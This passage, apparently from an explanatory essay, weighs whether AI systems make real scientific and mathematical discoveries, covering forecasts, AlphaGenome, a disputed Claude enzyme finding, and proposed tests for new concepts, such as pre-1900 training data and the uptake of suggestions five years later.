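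The case is also a reason to be cautious about forecasts. In October, Tao thought that people and AI together might prove the hypothesis by 2050. Expert forecasters gave only a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem before the end of the year, according to Understanding AI. A problem's reputation for depth is evidently a poor guide to how long AI will take to solve it.

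### Results outside mathematics

Outside mathematics, there is usually no proof for a program to check, so a result often needs an experiment or human judgement of its quality. Understanding AI suggests that the ability to solve the hardest mathematical problems may not generalise far beyond mathematics and programming, and that a model with this ability might still struggle to plan a wedding.

In biology, Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome Atlas predicts the molecular effects of about nine billion possible changes to human DNA, as Not Boring describes. The genome has about three billion letters, and each could change into any of three others. The predictions are a useful guide to which experiments to do, but they aren't discoveries yet, because biologists still have to find out which of them are right.

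In September 2026, Anthropic claimed that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. How much credit Claude deserves depends on what was already known. According to the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a group in Copenhagen says that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may have had the most important clues before it started, and a search of the published literature wouldn't reveal this. To divide the credit, somebody would have to compare what the group told Claude with what Claude added.

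*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of these difficulties by giving agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers on AI, so the agents couldn't repeat published answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Another company's model had a similar outcome on one of the questions. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may judge rival work on their own topic harshly. Still, the study separates two abilities that are easy to confuse, carrying out research and producing findings that experts accept.

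### Testing for new concepts

None of these cases was designed to test whether a machine can form a new concept. One way to test this, which would also bear on Felin and Holweg's claim, is to train a model only on texts written before a discovery. For example, Max Planck proposed in 1900 that hot objects exchange energy in fixed portions. To pass the test, a model given only earlier texts and the measurements Planck had would need to propose the same idea.

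Failure would be hard to interpret, because there may not be enough old text to train a capable model. If two million digitised books survive from before 1900, with 100,000 tokens each, they contain 200 billion tokens, a seventh of what Chinchilla was trained on. Researchers should therefore train a second model on the same amount of modern text. If that model can't do physics either, the first model's failure isn't evidence that AI can't form new concepts.

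Success could also be misleading, for instance if a modern preface in one of the books mentions Planck. And if the model makes 10,000 suggestions, a researcher who knows the answer can pick out the right one, which Planck's colleagues could not have done. The test should limit the number of suggestions and require the model to choose its best one and identify an experiment that would support it.

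A test on future discoveries would avoid these leaks, because answers that don't exist yet can't be in the training text. Researchers could give agents a field rather than a problem and ask them for new definitions and questions. They would mix these with suggestions from mathematicians and publish them all without saying who wrote which. Five years later, they would count how many from each source other people had taken up. The chain of theta lifts will get a similar test, although everyone knows where it came from. If number theorists still use it in 2031, on questions that nobody had in mind in 2026, it will be hard to deny that Claude contributed a new idea.
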